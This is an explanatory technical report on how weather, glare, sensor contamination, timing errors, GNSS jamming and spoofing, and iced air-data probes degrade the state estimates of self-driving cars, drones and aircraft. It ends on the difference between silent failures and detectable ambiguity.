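# Degraded perception in autonomous vehicles and aircraft

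## What an autonomous vehicle or aircraft knows about its surroundings

Perception in an autonomous vehicle or aircraft is degraded when the sensors, or the software that processes their data, give a poorer picture of the world than the designers meant the machine to rely on. Fog, low sun, mud on a lens or a lost satellite signal can cause this. Self-driving cars, drones and automated airliners act on a state estimate, which is the system's current best estimate of its own position and motion and of the objects around it. If that estimate is wrong, a machine that is otherwise working properly can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should.

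### From a sensor reading to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 m ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of driving software, divides the usual design into sensing, perception, planning and control, and divides the perception of other road users into detection, tracking and prediction. Data about the pedestrian pass through all these stages many times a second.

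A pedestrian appears in the raw readings as a patch of camera pixels, perhaps a few dozen laser echoes and a faint radar return. A detector, now usually a neural network, recognises the pattern in these unlabelled readings and outputs a three-dimensional box with a class ("pedestrian"), a centre, a size and an orientation.

A box from a single frame doesn't show how an object is moving. The tracker determines whether the boxes in successive frames show the same person, and calculates a velocity from the sequence. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object should be now and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. Suppose the last estimate put the pedestrian at 40 m. A tenth of a second later the car has moved 1.4 m, so the filter predicts 38.6 m, with a standard error of 1 m. The new detection gives 38.0 m, with a standard error of 0.5 m. The filter weights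 each figure by the inverse square of its error, so the measurement gets four times the weight of the prediction. The result is 38.1 m, with an error of about 0.45 m. That figure, with the velocity and the class, is the pedestrian's entry in the state estimate.

A detection describes the moment when the sensor took its reading, and the car has moved by the time the network finishes processing it. At 250 km/h, a car travels about seven metres in a tenth of a second. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a working system that merges separate detections from cameras, lidar and radar and explicitly corrects for their delay.

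The system then predicts the track a few seconds ahead, in which time the pedestrian may keep walking, stop or turn back. The planner chooses a path and speed to suit the prediction, and the controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, as *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes.

Errors in one stage of such a chain pass to the next. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the tracker has nothing to track, and the planner plans for an empty road. Some newer systems replace the chain with a single network trained to turn raw sensor data directly into a planned path. Stratil and colleagues name Wayve and NVIDIA among the companies taking this approach. These systems lose the explicit perception outputs, so an engineer may have no entry such as "pedestrian, 38 m" to check.

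An aircraft's autopilot, by contrast, mostly needs the aircraft's own state, such as its orientation, airspeed and altitude. A drone that has to avoid other traffic also needs something like the pedestrian chain, but at longer distances and with less time. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 60 m/s each close at 120 m/s, so detection at 2 km leaves under 17 seconds before they meet.

### What each sensor measures

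A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction, and no other common sensor is as good for telling a pedestrian from a post. But it does not measure distance. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) points out that software has to work out depth from geometry. A camera also depends on the available light.

Lidar emits its own light, so it works by day or night. The common design fires laser pulses and times their echoes. Light takes about 267 nanoseconds to reach a pedestrian 40 m away and return, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm. Lidar produces an accurate three-dimensional cloud of points, but without colour. The cloud has gaps between scan lines, and dark or mirror-like surfaces show up poorly, as *AD²* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving systems, notes.

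Radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz in cars, and measures the range, direction and speed of objects. It gets speed from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes. Radar works in the dark and handles bad weather far better than cameras or lidar do. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) explains that its lower resolution limits how well it can classify what it has detected. The Doppler shift also gives only the speed along the line of sight, so a pedestrian crossing at right angles to the beam produces almost no shift.

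These three sensors detect the vehicle's surroundings, but the vehicle also has to locate itself. It usually starts with a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS. The receiver times signals from at least four satellites and uses them to calculate its three coordinates and its own clock error. It doesn't detect surrounding objects, and a receiver with a single antenna can't determine which way a stationary vehicle is facing.

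Inertial sensors need no outside signal. Accelerometers measure acceleration and gyroscopes measure rate of turn, and software adds these up into velocity, heading and position. The software also adds up the sensors' errors, so a constant accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² grows into 18 m of position error after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. The errors of real sensors also drift over time. Inertial sensors are therefore very accurate over seconds but need correction from another source over minutes.

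An airspeed probe, or pitot tube, faces forward and measures the pressure of the oncoming air. The difference between this pressure and that of the still air around the aircraft gives the aircraft's speed through the air, on which lift depends. It does not give the speed over the ground, because the probe cannot measure the wind.

Altimeters come in two main kinds. A barometric altimeter converts air pressure into height above a reference level that the crew sets. Near sea level, an error of one hectopascal in that setting changes the reading by about 8 m, and the instrument does not detect terrain. A radio altimeter measures height above the surface by timing an echo from the ground, but it works only at low altitude and only straight down, so it cannot warn of a hill ahead.

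### The uncertainty is an estimate too

No sensor gives an exact value, so a state estimate consists of a best guess and its uncertainty. The planner needs both, because a distance of 40 m, give or take 1 m, calls for different driving from one of 40 m, give or take 15 m.

The stated error is also calculated, and it can be wrong. Suppose the estimate puts a pedestrian 40 m away with a stated error of 1 m, but the pedestrian is really 30 m away. The estimate is off by ten times its stated error, and this can't be detected from either figure. Suppose the planner then brakes gently from 14 m/s, at 2.8 m/s², to stop 5 m short of the pedestrian's estimated position. If the error persists, the car reaches the pedestrian at 5.3 m/s, about 19 km/h. With a stated error of 15 m, a cautious planner would have braked harder from the start.

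Engineers call an estimator consistent if its stated uncertainty can be trusted. *CoCo-InEKF* (2026), a paper on state estimation in robots, defines a consistent estimator as one that is unbiased and whose actual errors match the uncertainty it reports. The usual test divides the square of the actual error by the square of the stated error. For a single quantity such as distance, the result should average 1 over many trials. An average well above 1 indicates overconfidence, and one well below 1 indicates excessive caution. In the pedestrian example, the result is 100. The test requires the true value, which engineers can have in simulation or on a test track, but which a car in traffic does not have.

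*Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch* (2025) distinguishes two faults that can produce such a score. In the first, the system misstates the size of its uncertainty, for example by reporting 1 m when the readings scatter by 10 m. In the second, the readings do scatter by 1 m, but every reading also has the same 10 m offset. The mean squared error is the scatter squared plus the offset squared, which in the second case is 1 + 100 = 101 m². I find the offset more worrying because averaging reduces only the scatter.

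 A hundred independent readings would bring the stated error down to 0.1 m and leave the estimate 10 m out.

*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel, 2026) simulates a mobile-phone base station tracking a drone. A better antenna array cut the spread of the final altitude estimates over five runs from 12.7 m to 0.2 m, but the estimates still had a bias of 6.0 m.

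Neural networks add another difficulty because they learn their confidence from training data. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, tested seven networks that turn camera images into three-dimensional points, each with a confidence value. Such networks are trained to minimise C·e − α·log C, where e is the error of a point, C its confidence and α a constant. The first term penalises confidence in points with large errors, and the second rewards confidence in any point. The best C is α divided by the average error of similar points, so α/C can serve as an estimate of the error. But that average comes from the training data and may not hold for new scenes.

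In tests on 13 datasets, including driving scenes, the errors that general-purpose vision networks predicted for their own output were off by a factor of 2.4 in the median case, nearly always because they were too small. The gap widened as confidence rose. For one network, MASt3R, the real error was about twice the predicted one at the lowest confidence and 15 times at the highest. The networks ranked their points fairly well, so low confidence still identified the worse points, but not the size of their errors. A simple correction reduced the median factor to 1.35 on datasets left out of the fitting, but no correction available to a deployed system worked reliably scene by scene. These networks are not driving systems, but *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar problem in the detectors that cars use, whose uncertainty estimates become inaccurate in unfamiliar conditions such as heavy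 rain or snow unless they are recalibrated.

### Where a system may operate, and who takes over

An error figure is therefore reliable only to the extent that the test conditions match the conditions of use. This is one reason developers have to state where their system is meant to work, which is called its operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines this as the operating conditions for which an automated driving system is specifically designed, including limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of a single city, at any hour, except in heavy snow.

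*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems for On-Road Motor Vehicles* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) provides the standard vocabulary for who does the driving and sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. In driver assistance, which in this report means Levels 1 and 2, the system steers, controls speed or does both, while a human supervises and must be ready to take over at any time. The levels describe the role that the design assigns to a person rather than what the person actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance despite its name. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, classes it as partial automation.

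A driverless vehicle carries only passengers or nobody at all, and no one on board has to step in. Waymo's robotaxis, the familiar example, combine cameras, radar and lidar, according to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), whereas Tesla's system relies on cameras. At Level 3, which lies in between, the system does all the driving within its domain, but a person must be ready to respond to a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request.

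Fallback is the response when normal operation can no longer continue safely. For road vehicles, ISO and SAE International specify two triggers for it, a failure that affects the driving or an exit from the operational design domain. The human may take over the driving or stop the vehicle. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to stop the vehicle by itself. The system or the human must notice a trigger to respond to it, and a plausible but wrong state estimate can hide either one.

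If the trip cannot or should not continue, the goal of fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition does not specify where the car must stop, so it includes both pulling onto the shoulder and stopping in the lane, where the car may be in other people's way.

An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of a car's safe stop. A car travelling at 14 m/s and braking hard at 7 m/s² stops in two seconds and 14 m, and then needs hardly any state estimate to stay where it is. An aeroplane that slows too much loses the lift it needs to stay up. A multirotor drone can hover, but hovering drains the battery and requires good, continuous estimates of the drone's tilt and motion. Even when its sensors fail, an aircraft in flight must keep flying or land, and it needs some usable estimate for both. An airliner at 250 knots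 covers nearly 8 km each minute while its crew work out which instrument to trust.

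## How weather, light and lost signals corrupt the picture

Weather, light and radio interference can damage a state estimate in three ways. They can remove data, so that a pedestrian 40 m ahead goes undetected. They can add false data, so that a cloud of spray registers as an object on an empty road. They can also shift true data, so that the pedestrian appears at 45 m or the car's own position moves one lane to the left. Shifted data are harder for software to detect than missing data because they look like ordinary data. Most conditions have more than one of these effects, and the same fog or rain affects a camera, a lidar and a radar differently.

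### Fog

Fog consists of water droplets roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre across, which scatter light. In uniform fog, every metre removes the same fraction of the remaining light. The fraction left after a distance R is therefore exp(−bR), where b, the extinction coefficient, is larger in denser fog. Meteorologists define visibility, V, as the distance over which a light beam falls to 5% of its original strength. Setting exp(−bV) equal to 0.05 gives bV = ln 20 ≈ 3, so V ≈ 3/b.

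Suppose the visibility is 100 m, so the extinction coefficient b is 0.03 per metre, and a pedestrian stands 50 m ahead. Light from the pedestrian crosses the fog once to reach a camera, and 22% of it arrives (exp(−1.5)). A lidar pulse travels 50 m out and 50 m back, so the sensor receives only 5% of the energy that would return in clear air (exp(−3)). At 100 m, the figures fall to 5% for the camera and 0.25% for the lidar.

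A lidar echo also weakens with the square of the distance, even in clear air. In *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) used a lidar that can detect a dark target, reflecting 10% of the light, at 220 m. Distance and poor visibility together would cut this range to about 50 m when the visibility is 100 m, and to about 32 m when the visibility is 50 m.

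Fog also adds false data. Droplets a few metres from the lidar send back only a tiny part of the pulse, but because they are so close, their echo can be stronger than the weakened echo of a car behind them. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) builds this effect into a simulated driving dataset. Where the fog's echo is stronger, the simulator replaces the true point with a false one nearer the sensor, so the data show something closer in place of the car.

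Part of this loss happens inside the sensor, because commercial lidars usually report only the two or three strongest echoes of each pulse. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) recorded the complete returning signal in a car park, with vehicles 10 to 20 m away behind drifting artificial fog. In their densest fog category, the vehicles' echoes had lost more than 60% of their clear-air strength. The vehicle's echo was the strongest one for only 11.6% of the pulses aimed at a vehicle, and among the three strongest for 34.9%. For the other pulses, a normal lidar would have discarded whatever remained of the vehicle's echo before detection software could use it.

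Fog reduces the contrast in a camera image by shifting the brightness of every object towards that of the fog. The brightness that reaches a pixel is J·t + A·(1 − t), where J is the object's own brightness, A is the brightness of the fog and t is exp(−bR), with R the distance to the object and b the fog's extinction coefficient. Suppose a dark coat of brightness 20 is in front of a wall of brightness 100, in fog of brightness 200. At 50 m, with t at 22%, the coat appears at about 160 and the wall at about 178, so the difference between them falls from 80 to about 18.

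Panwar and colleagues measured how fog affects YOLOv8, a widely used camera detector. They rendered the same scenes in clear air and in three densities of fog, and tested the detector on 7,188 images at each density. The table gives its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more of the vehicles and draws fewer false boxes. The lidar column follows from the attenuation law.

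| Visibility | Lidar energy left after 50 m out and back | Detector trained in clear air | Detector trained in the same fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 0.692 | – |
| 165 m | 17% | 0.561 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.459 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.25% | 0.272 | 0.647 |

Most of the damage came from missed vehicles. In the densest fog, the detector trained in clear air found 25% of vehicles, down from 62%, while the share of its boxes that were correct fell only from 81% to 69%. Training in fog recovered nearly all the loss, so much of the information was still in the images and the detector had not learned to use it. Removing haze from the images before detection helped less, with the best method recovering between a third and a half of the loss. The method that produced the most faithful images gave no advantage in detection. These results are simulated and cover only vehicles, and the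 fog formula leaves out water on the lens, so real losses could well be larger.

Measured and simulated lidar ranges in fog vary widely, even at the same visibility. In *FogDrive*, almost no lidar points remained beyond 36 m when visibility was 50 m. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, cites a limit of 20 m for the same visibility. Yet Smith and colleagues still received plenty of points from a highly reflective test target in natural fog at about 50 m visibility. Range depends on the fog, the laser, the receiver and the target, and a pedestrian in dark clothes is much harder to detect than a reflective test panel.

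In the thickest fog, lidar range becomes very short. Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, estimated b at 0.21 to 0.22 per metre in two recordings from real vehicles, which corresponds to a visibility of about 14 m. The lidar's estimated maximum range was 17 to 19 m, which a car travelling at 14 m/s covers in about 1.3 seconds.

Radar waves at 77 GHz are about 4 mm long, a hundred times the size of the largest fog droplets, and they pass through fog with very little loss. Panwar and colleagues therefore assumed that fog doesn't affect radar and left the radar data in their simulation unchanged, so their results aren't evidence that radar works in fog.

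### Rain and spray

Raindrops are far larger and fewer than fog droplets. Many are half a millimetre to a few millimetres across, close enough to the radar wavelength to scatter and absorb radar waves as well as light.

The best recent measurements come from Smith and colleagues at Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office. They set up fixed targets across 250 m of open ground at Cardington and pointed radars, lidars and cameras at them from January 2022 to March 2024. The site had 1,062 hours of rain in that time and 206 hours with visibility below 1,000 m. Unlike most earlier researchers, they measured the weather at several points between the sensors and the targets. So far they have published case studies of a few days.

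On 20 October 2022 the rain briefly reached 112 mm per hour, about as heavy as rain gets in Britain, with some hail. The radar echo from a target 175 m away fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal strength, and the target almost vanished. A straight-line fit to the whole day's data shows the echo losing about 0.16 decibels for each additional millimetre of rain per hour. Moderate rain of 10 mm per hour would therefore weaken the echo at that distance by less than 2 decibels, which is minor. The fit was least reliable in the heaviest rain, where the loss matters most.

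Rain also adds false data close to a radar. In a chamber test described in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) found that their radar detected raindrops up to about 5 m away in light rain and 11 m away in heavy rain. It still detected an approaching car in every condition they tried.

The lidar results from Cardington are harder to interpret. In the heavy burst of rain, the echo from the target weakened, as expected, but the number of points on the target rose. Smith and colleagues suggest that the wet surface scattered more light back from places that had been too faint to register. In the lighter rain later that day, the echo's strength followed neither the rain rate nor the visibility. By contrast, in experiments cited in *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, rain of 45 mm per hour reduced the number of valid points by 45% and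 the recognition distance by about 30%. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the chance of detecting distant objects by lidar in heavy rain below 50%. Rain clearly degrades lidar overall, but the number of points on one object is a poor measure of how well a lidar is working.

A wet road also reduces lidar data. Dry asphalt scatters some of the pulse back to the sensor, but a puddle reflects most of it onward, like a mirror. In the 2023 chamber test, ground points fell from about 14,000 in dry conditions to 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in very dense fog. If the deflected pulse hits a car and returns by the same route, the lidar records a longer path and places a false copy of the car below the road surface.

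Spray from tyres is more localised than rain. A truck on a wet motorway trails a dense cloud of droplets that moves at the truck's speed and has a fairly definite shape. Lidar can register the cloud as a compact group of points, which a detector can mistake for a vehicle. The cloud also hides whatever is ahead of it.

### Snow and dust

Snowflakes block a camera's view of small or distant objects, and snow on the ground covers lane markings and kerbs. Each flake near a lidar sensor can produce a false point. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) reports that falling snow produced between 0.7% and 28% of all lidar points in snowfall recorded in Michigan's Upper Peninsula.

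Yang and Bos tested five lidar detectors on 4,100 labelled frames from Michigan, containing about 30,000 cars, and on a second dataset from Canada. In both, detection of cars improved as snowfall increased. Deleting the snowflakes from the Michigan data raised the scores by a further 6.7% on average, so falling snow does harm detection, but some other factor more than offset that harm.

The cars in heavier snow returned more points. Clean car paint reflects a laser somewhat like a mirror, so a pulse that arrives at a shallow angle bounces away. A layer of snow scatters the pulse in all directions, including back to the sensor, and makes the car bigger. Yang and Bos had seen both effects in a separate controlled comparison of clean and snow-covered vehicles. They tested only cars, and a pedestrian has a much smaller surface and does not collect snow overnight as a parked car does. An average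 score for "heavy snow" may therefore reflect snow-covered parked cars and be a poor guide to detecting a person crossing the road.

Settled snow can also cause errors even when lidar measures accurately, because it moves the surfaces being measured. The outer surface of a snow-covered car is several centimetres further out than its bodywork, and a bank of ploughed snow moves the apparent edge of the road. A vehicle that locates itself by matching lidar points to a stored map may then find a good match in slightly the wrong place.

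Dust and smoke weaken light in the same way as fog, with b depending on the number and size of the particles. A drone or helicopter can raise its own dust cloud when it lands, just as it most needs to measure its height and sideways drift. Airborne dust and smoke barely affect radar signals, while rain and snow can affect them significantly, according to findings cited in *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (Zhang, Abdulatif and colleagues, 2024).

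### Water, dirt and ice on the sensor itself

Rain, snow or fog in the air degrades a sensor's view of distant objects most, because signal loss grows with distance. A drop of water or a patch of mud on the sensor degrades its view of everything behind that spot, near or far, and stays there after the weather improves.

Smith and colleagues measured how sharply the Cardington camera reproduced the edge of a black-and-white target. During several hours of light rain, at less than 7 mm per hour, the image stayed sharp for about half an hour. Then drops formed on the window of the camera's housing, and at times the image was less sharp than in the earlier downpour. Neither the rain rate nor the visibility would have predicted this. After the downpour, the radar, lidar and camera all took some time to recover, probably because their windows and the targets had to dry first.

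The same effect probably explains why radar echoes grew steadily weaker on a foggy morning in March 2022, even though visibility stayed about equally low for hours. Smith and colleagues attribute the decline to water collecting on the radar and on the targets. Water from fog affects radar when it settles on the radar's cover, although fog in the air has little effect.

Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, measured how much water and dust on a radar cover weaken the signal. They spread water, standard test dust and mixtures of the two on a plastic plate similar to a radar cover and passed radar waves through it. Three grams of dry dust weakened the signal by at most 3 decibels. Three millilitres of water weakened it by more than 20 decibels where the layer was thick. Wet mud mostly caused losses of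 10 to 15 decibels, though the loss from a thick layer of coarse mud also exceeded 20. Mud that looked dry could still cause a loss of 3 decibels because it held some moisture.

These figures apply to one pass through the cover, but a radar signal passes through it twice. An echo's strength also falls with the fourth power of distance. A loss of 6 decibels each way therefore leaves one sixteenth of the power, which halves the detection range. A loss of 20 decibels each way would cut the range to a tenth, from 200 m to 20 m. However, the plate lay flat, and much of the water would run off an upright cover on a car, so sticky wet mud or slush is the more realistic problem.

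Dirt and ice on a lidar block the beam in some directions and weaken it in others, leaving holes in the point cloud that turn with the vehicle. Water drops can bend the beam and shift the points slightly. Wipers, air jets, heaters and water-repellent coatings help. Waymo says that automated cleaning and heating keep its robotaxis' sensors clear enough to continue without pulling over, but its statement includes no figures.

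### The limits of radar in any weather

Radar is the most robust of the three sensors in fog and dust, but it has weaknesses even in clear weather.

Vehicle radar has coarse angular resolution. The narrowest angle an antenna can separate is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a wavelength of 3.9 mm and an antenna 10 cm wide, that is 0.039 radians, or about 2.2 degrees. At 100 m, this angle spans 3.9 m, more than the width of a typical motorway lane. If a broken-down car on the hard shoulder and a metal sign beside the lane are both stationary and at the same distance, such a radar may report them as one object somewhere between the two. The reflections are real but the reported position is wrong, which can place a harmless object in the vehicle's path or a dangerous one outside it.

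Radar waves also bounce off smooth metal and concrete. An echo that travels from a car to a crash barrier and then to the radar takes a longer path than a direct echo and arrives from the barrier's direction. The radar then shows a second car beyond the barrier, moving in step with the real one. Possenti and colleagues list such ghost targets among the environmental faults of radar, together with interference from other radars. The real car is usually still in the data, so the main effect is false objects, which can cause unnecessary braking.

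Pedestrians return much weaker radar echoes than cars. When heavy rain or water on the radar's cover weakens all echoes by the same factor, the pedestrian is likely to disappear first. The radar may therefore still track a truck ahead but no longer detect a person beside it.

### Glare

Low sun and oncoming headlights affect a camera in several ways at once, the simplest of which is saturation. Each pixel collects electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it, up to a limit. Beyond that limit, its reading stays at the maximum however bright the scene is. A traffic light in front of the setting sun may lie in a patch of pure white that contains no information about the light's colour.

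An ordinary camera sensor can record a brightness ratio of about 1,000 to 1 in a single exposure. At the end of a tunnel on a sunny day, the ratio between the road outside and the tunnel wall can be far greater. High-dynamic-range cameras handle this by combining short exposures, which keep the bright areas below saturation, with long ones, which bring out the dark areas. Those designed for cars can reach a ratio of about a million to one.

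When a camera combines exposures taken at different moments, an object that moves between them can appear blurred or doubled. Many LED lamps switch on and off too fast for a person to notice, and a very short exposure can fall entirely in the dark part of the cycle, so that a working traffic light appears unlit in the image. Camera designers use longer exposures on less sensitive pixels to reduce this flicker.

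High dynamic range helps much less against veiling light, which is sunlight scattered across the image by dust, scratches and moisture on the windscreen or lens. It adds a roughly even haze to the whole picture. If a dark coat produces 50 electrons in a pixel and the background produces 100, the difference is 50. Light arrives at random, and the count typically fluctuates by its square root, so the background varies by about 10 and the coat is easy to detect. If scattered light adds 10,000 electrons to both, the difference is still 50, but the fluctuation rises to about 100. Software can subtract the average haze but not the random fluctuation. Averaging over many pixels helps more with large objects than with small, distant ones.

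Lens flare adds false data. Some of the light from a very bright source bounces between surfaces inside the lens and forms spots or rings elsewhere in the image. A flare spot from a headlight can look like another lamp. It moves as the camera turns, but not as a real, stationary object would.

Sunlight contains the infrared wavelengths that a lidar uses. When the sun is nearly in line with a target, the receiver collects extra light that can mask faint echoes and produce scattered false points. Glare does not affect radar.

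### Lost frames, wrong times and misaligned sensors

Data can also go wrong after the sensor has measured correctly. Possenti and colleagues describe how ageing timing circuits can make a lidar drop frames, lose synchronisation or stop sending data. If one frame in ten is missing, the tracker can usually fill the gap with its prediction. Repeated frames can do more harm, because a camera that keeps sending the same picture delivers a sharp, well-exposed image of a road that has since changed.

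A wrong timestamp can put accurate sensor data in the wrong place. Suppose a vehicle is turning at 20 degrees per second and the software timestamps a lidar scan 0.1 seconds too late. The software then positions the scan using a heading that is off by 2 degrees, so an object 50 m away appears 1.7 m to one side. On a straight road at constant speed, the same fault would change only the object's apparent distance, so it may go unnoticed until the first sharp bend.

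Heat and vibration can slowly turn a sensor on its mounting. A rotation of 1 degree shifts the measured position of an object 50 m away by almost 0.9 m to the side. Each reading still looks normal, even though all of them are off by the same angle.

### Blocked and false satellite signals

Signals from navigation satellites travel more than 20,000 km and are extremely weak when they arrive, at around a tenth of a millionth of a billionth of a watt. A tunnel or a car park blocks them completely. Tall buildings block some satellites and reflect the signals of others. If a reflected signal travels an extra 30 m, the receiver overestimates its distance to that satellite by 30 m.

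Beigi and Park (2025), in *Impact of Critical Situations on Autonomous Vehicles and Strategies for Improvement*, state that satellite positioning is usually accurate to within 1 to 10 m, or 1 to 5 cm with corrections from a network of fixed reference stations. The corrections remove errors that the station and the vehicle share, such as delays in the upper atmosphere, but not errors caused by signals reflecting off a building beside the vehicle. Positioning can therefore be least accurate in city streets, where a vehicle needs to know which lane it is in.

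Deliberate or accidental radio interference can affect satellite navigation in two ways. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position and normally reports the loss. Spoofing supplies false signals that the receiver accepts as real, so it continues to report a position, speed and time, all of which may be wrong. The reported position can jump hundreds of kilometres at once, which is easy to notice, or the error can start small and grow.

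A drone that uses satellite positioning to hover will start to drift if it loses the signal and has no camera or other sensor to hold its place. If it accepts a false position, it will fly away from the right spot to correct an error that does not exist.

### Airliners in areas of interference

GPS interference became an everyday problem for airlines in 2024, mainly around the Baltic, the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean and other areas near conflicts. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and other flight staff, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. The airline association IATA found that the rate at which airliners lost their GPS signal rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in spring 2024 after interference forced two of its aircraft to turn back.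 Tartu's approach procedures depended on GPS, and the airport introduced alternatives before flights resumed.

Sweden's transport agency received 733 reports of disturbed satellite signals between January and late August 2025, up from 55 in all of 2023. In November 2025, crews reported false signals while using satellite-based approaches to Delhi, one of the world's busiest airports.

A false position can spread to several systems on an airliner. The flight management computer may steer the aircraft along a path offset from the real route. The aircraft also broadcasts its satellite position to air traffic control and other aircraft, so their displays can show it in the wrong place. Clocks can jump by hours or years, which can disrupt the digital data link with controllers. On some aircraft, the inertial system blends satellite data into its own position and can remain wrong after the real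 signals return.

False terrain warnings are the most alarming effect of spoofing for crews. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground and warns if the projected path meets a hillside. If spoofing shifts the reported position into a mountain range, or makes the reported height too low, a system that is working correctly can give a false warning. Crews cruising at around 10,000 m, higher than any mountain on Earth, have received urgent spoken commands to pull up.

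At that height the warning is clearly false, but the crew has very little time to judge the same warning on an approach at night. Pilots train to obey it at once, and repeated false alarms weaken that habit. Some crews switch off the map-based part of the system for a while after spoofing, which stops both false and real warnings from that part. That leaves the basic warning modes, which rely on the downward-facing radio altimeter.

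### Iced airspeed probes and frozen vanes

An aircraft also needs measurements of the air flowing past it, which satellites can't provide. Its pitot tubes and other air-data sensors stick out into the airflow or open directly onto it, where ice, water, insects and dirt can reach them. Heaters keep the probes free of ice in most conditions, but near large storms at high altitude, a probe can take in ice crystals faster than its heater can melt them. On the ground, wasps can build a nest in a tube within hours, and maintenance staff sometimes leave a protective cover on.

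A pitot tube has a front opening and a small drain hole for water, and the airspeed error depends on which of them ice blocks. If ice blocks only the front opening, the pressure inside escapes through the drain hole and the indicated speed falls towards zero. If ice blocks both, the pressure stays trapped, and the airspeed indicator responds to changes in altitude instead of speed, as an altimeter would.

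When an aircraft climbs through 3,000 m at an indicated 250 knots, the pressure in its pitot tube is about 105 hectopascals higher than that of the surrounding air. If ice closes both of the tube's openings and the aircraft climbs another 300 m, the outside pressure falls by about 26 hectopascals while the trapped pressure stays the same. The difference grows to 131 hectopascals, and since it varies roughly with the square of the speed, the displayed speed rises to about 280 knots even though the aircraft has not accelerated. A pilot or autopilot that responds by raising the nose or reducing power slows the aircraft, but the displayed speed keeps rising as long as the aircraft continues to climb.

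Tape or ice can cover an aircraft's static ports, the small holes in the fuselage used to measure the pressure of the surrounding air. The altimeter then stays at the last height it showed, and the indicated speed is too low in a climb and too high in a descent.

An angle-of-attack vane is a small fin on the side of an aircraft's nose that turns to line up with the airflow. It measures the angle at which the air meets the wing, which determines how close the wing is to losing lift. If water gets into the vane's bearing and freezes during cruise, the vane stops turning and keeps reporting the normal cruising angle. That reading is correct in steady flight, so the error appears only when the aircraft slows down and raises its nose, which is when the measurement matters. If two vanes freeze at the same angle, they give the same reading, so a system that compares several vanes may reject the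 one that still works.

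## Silent failure and detectable ambiguity

Two angle-of-attack vanes frozen at the same angle are more dangerous than a jammed satellite receiver, even though the receiver has lost more information. The vanes' readings look normal, so nothing prompts the crew or the autopilot to stop relying on them.

The vanes are an example of silent failure, which is a wrong output that looks normal and that the system does not flag as doubtful. Detectable ambiguity is doubt that the system can register because data are missing, confidence is low or sources disagree.

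| | Not flagged | Flagged as doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Output right | Normal operation | False alarm |
| Output wrong | Silent failure (a missed detection) | Detected failure |

Every measurement has some error, so "wrong" here means off by more than the task can tolerate. A car that plans to stop 5 m short of a pedestrian can tolerate a 1 m error but not a 10 m one. Detectable ambiguity covers the whole right-hand column because an output that the system flags as uncertain may still be right.

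The planner receives the same input, such as "pedestrian, 40 m", whether perception is working normally or failing silently, so it plans the same manoeuvre. Engineers usually learn of a silent failure from a crash, a near miss or a later comparison with better data, whereas a flagged failure appears in the vehicle's log straight away. The number of logged failures is therefore a poor guide to the number of silent ones.

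### Faults, limits and unfamiliar scenes

A part can give a wrong output without being broken, and the car industry has a separate standard for this case. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, including software defects. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when everything works as built but the design isn't good enough for the situation. It uses the term "triggering condition" for an event that exposes such a weakness, like low sun or an oddly shaped trailer.

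Faults and performance limits can both be either silent or detectable. Software detects a severed camera cable almost at once, but it may never detect a frozen vane. When a camera reaches its limit facing the setting sun, the block of pixels stuck at the maximum is easy to detect. When a detector reaches its limit in fog and misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, it outputs a list of objects that leaves the pedestrian out. The difference between a fault and a limit matters most for the remedy. If a working sensor has reached a limit, a self-test will not reveal a problem, and a second sensor of the same type will have the same limit in the same conditions.

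Missing data are usually easier to detect than wrong data, but not always. If a lidar pulse hits a black car and no echo returns, the gap in the point cloud can look like open road. Software avoids this mistake only if it distinguishes space measured as empty from space not measured. Wrong data can also be obvious, as when a spoofed position jumps hundreds of kilometres.

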